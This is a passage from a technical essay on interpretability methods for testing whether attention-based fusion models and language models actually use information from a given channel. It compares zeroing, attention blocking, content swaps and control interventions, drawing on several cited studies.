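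The benchmark also includes two networks that encode the knowledge graph and the drugs' molecular structure separately and then fuse them, a design closer to the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. In one of them, MKG-FENN, zeroing the graph embeddings of both drugs changed the predicted probability of an interaction by 0.309 on average. Swapping one drug for another that does not interact with its partner changed it by only 0.075. The two tests are not exactly matched, since one zeroes both drugs' embeddings and the other replaces one drug, and this network classified 98% of the test pairs as interactions. Still, the zeroing result alone would have been a misleading measure of how well the model uses the graph's content.

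### Indirect routes in transformers

In a weighted sum like HAN's, a channel reaches the prediction head only through its own term, $\beta_m h^{(m)}$. Setting $\beta_m$ to zero removes that term. Transformers are harder to control because tokens exchange information in every layer. By the time the answer token attends to an instruction word, that word's vector may already contain information from the knowledge graph.

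Suppose the answer token puts a weight of 0.2 on a graph token, 0.5 on an instruction token and 0.3 on the rest. In the layer below, the instruction token puts a weight of 0.3 on the graph token. Multiplying the weights along each route gives 0.2 for the direct route and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ for the indirect one. If the tester blocks the direct route, the softmax raises the instruction token's weight to $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which strengthens the indirect route from 0.15 to about 0.19.

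A small drop after blocking attention doesn't show that a model ignores a channel, and a large drop may partly come from the extra weight on other tokens. Liang and colleagues make both points, and say that their results for pairs without a mediator don't isolate active use of a channel.

Serrano and Smith found signs of the same mixing in recurrent networks, which pass information along the text before the attention layer. Changing these models' predictions required removing many more items than it did for models whose encoders used only neighbouring words. Models with no such encoder changed their predictions after the fewest removals. An attention weight on a word's vector can therefore be a weight on information from elsewhere in the document.

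Transformers also have many attention heads that can substitute for one another. Three heads in Liang and colleagues' model gave 51% to 60% of their attention to graph tokens, but blocking all three lowered AUROC by only 0.019 for pharmacokinetic pairs with a mediator, less than a tenth of the effect of blocking every head.

Forcing attention towards a channel raises similar problems. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested audio language models on recordings of six people speaking in turn. In 100 heads, Das raised the attention scores for one speaker's segment and lowered those for the other five. The models then described the chosen speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. Without the change, they described the requested speaker in only 6% to 16%. But about four fifths of the attention that the chosen segment gained came from the prompt's text and from an early token that normally absorbs spare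 attention, so the change mostly moved attention from text to audio rather than between speakers.

A cleaner version would keep the total attention on the channels constant. If two channels hold 0.1 and 0.2 and other tokens hold 0.7, the tester could give 0.3 to one channel and 0 to the other, and leave the 0.7 unchanged. This would avoid taking weight from the prompt, but it would not undo the mixing in earlier layers. HAN doesn't have this mixing because its meta-paths stay separate until the fusion step.

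### Controls in "Reading Is Not Using"

An intervention can change a prediction just by disturbing the model. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) measured this disturbance in language models that read company reports and recommend buying or selling shares. They inserted a paragraph about a risk, such as a debt limit that the company was close to breaching, and compared the model's judgment with its average judgment over five neutral paragraphs inserted in the same place.

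The main model became 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling when the report was 2,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 0.4 points, no larger than the effect of inserting irrelevant paragraphs. The model could still state the facts correctly for all 12 companies when asked, so information can be available to a model without affecting its decision.

To find out how the paragraph affected the judgment in the first place, Liu and Liu cut off attention to it. They began with the heads that responded most to its content, and used two controls: cutting off the same access in random heads, and cutting off access to the wrong passage. Blocking the selected heads did not change the judgment. They then blocked every head and subtracted the effect of the same block on a neutral paragraph. If $D$ is the judgment, $T$ the report with the risk and $N$ the neutral version,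 this gives

$$\big[D(T) - D(T_{\text{blocked}})\big] - \big[D(N) - D(N_{\text{blocked}})\big].$$

The second bracket measures the disturbance from blocking that position when it holds a neutral paragraph instead of the risk. It was close to zero, and the difference between the two brackets was 44% to 48% of the risk paragraph's influence. Another control, which blocked a passage with no relevant content, gave unstable results across companies. Liu and Liu report it as a failed control and leave it out of the estimate. The neutral paragraph is the better comparison because it occupies the same position as the risk.

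Information in this model could also travel through layers that compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. Replacing the memory formed while reading the risk paragraph with one formed while reading neutral text removed about 65% of the paragraph's influence, even though attention could still reach it. A sham version swapped the memories of two neutral reports. It moved the judgment by an average of 0.046, ignoring direction, which was 37% of the size of the real effect. With direction included, the average was only 0.008, so the sham swap disturbed the judgment substantially but did not consistently favour buying or selling.

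### Testing dependence, content and reading in turn

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) develops a sequence of tests for models whose parts communicate through a shared channel. Its main test model, AFGW, is a small language model in which four modules send messages to a common workspace. Softmax weights combine these messages into one vector, much as fusion attention combines channels. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the second module needs information from the first.

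The first test of dependence was to set the combined message to zero. Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both modules, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one. The models answered only 21% to 27% of the two-module questions correctly, although the best predictor using only the answering module's memory would have scored 46% to 53%. Part of the drop therefore came from the models' failure to cope without the channel, not from the missing information. Replacing the message with an average one or with one from another example gave a similar result in four smaller training runs.

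He and Wu next tested the message's content by replacing the first module's message with the one it produced for another example, the donor. In one case, the original facts place Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, while the donor's facts place Bill in the kitchen with the football. A model that ignores the message should still answer "room", and one that only passes on the donor's answer should say "kitchen". If the second module combines Bill's name from the message with its own memory, the answer should be "hospital". The models gave this combined answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

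The distinct answers matter because other tests can miss differences between models. He and Wu tested two models with the same architecture but different training data. Zeroing the workspace made both fail, and an ordinary swap, in which the donor's answer and the combined answer were the same, also affected both alike. With three distinct answers, one model passed on the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the combined answer in all 512.

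The third test located where the answering module read the message. After swapping in the donor's message, He and Wu restored only the queries that this module would normally have sent to its own memory. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then did the reverse, keeping the original message but installing the queries that the swap had produced, and this reproduced the swap's output in 2,047 cases. The message therefore worked by changing what the module looked up. (A fourth test, in a related model, checked whether several modules could use the same message.)

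Swaps also detected use of the workspace that zeroing largely missed. In two models with a second route between the modules, zeroing the workspace eliminated only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers. The swap changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matched size, so the models were using the workspace even though it was replaceable.

He and Wu trained four models with every workspace weight fixed at 1/5, and these models still used the messages in the same way. A model can therefore rely heavily on a channel's content even when the channel's attention weight carries no information.

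### Controls for a forced-attention test

A content swap would be the most useful addition to the forced settings. For each movie, the tester would replace the actor embedding with one from a movie of a different predicted genre, keep the learned fusion weights, and count how often the prediction changes. This takes little compute in HAN because the tester can store the channel embeddings. In the earlier example of two redundant channels, where both single-channel scores were perfect, the swap would identify which channel the model relies on.

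The tester could also shuffle a channel's embeddings among all the movies and then force all the weight onto that channel. The head would get realistic embeddings with the wrong content, and its score would be a baseline for measuring what the real content adds. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, used a similar control with a language model that kept trying to use a broken tool. The model gave up in 8% of runs, and a supportive message raised that to 36%. The same words in scrambled order drew more attention than the original message (0.55 compared with 0.43), but the model still gave up in 8% of runs.

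Random changes of the same size would help to interpret a drop in macro-F1. Forcing moves each movie's mixture by a known distance, so the tester can move it the same distance in a random direction and compare the scores. If the random change lowers the score as much, the drop is weak evidence about the forced channel. The tester needs more than one random draw. When Das used random sets of attention heads as controls, accuracy differed by up to 0.64 between five draws on one model.

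If a model computes new weights for each input, swapping a channel's embedding can change the weights as well as the content. The tester can separate the two effects with two runs, as He and Wu did with memory queries. The first run combines the swapped embedding with the original weights, and the second combines the original embedding with the weights produced by the swap. These runs are unnecessary for HAN because its weight vector is fixed.

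The remaining controls are harder to transfer. A single fusion layer has no set of heads to block at random, and with two channels there is no equivalent of the wrong passage, since any weight taken from one channel goes to the other. He and Wu's three-answer design needs a task with a known rule for combining the channels. It would work for finding a football but not for predicting a film's genre, because no rule gives the correct genre for one film's actors combined with another film's director.
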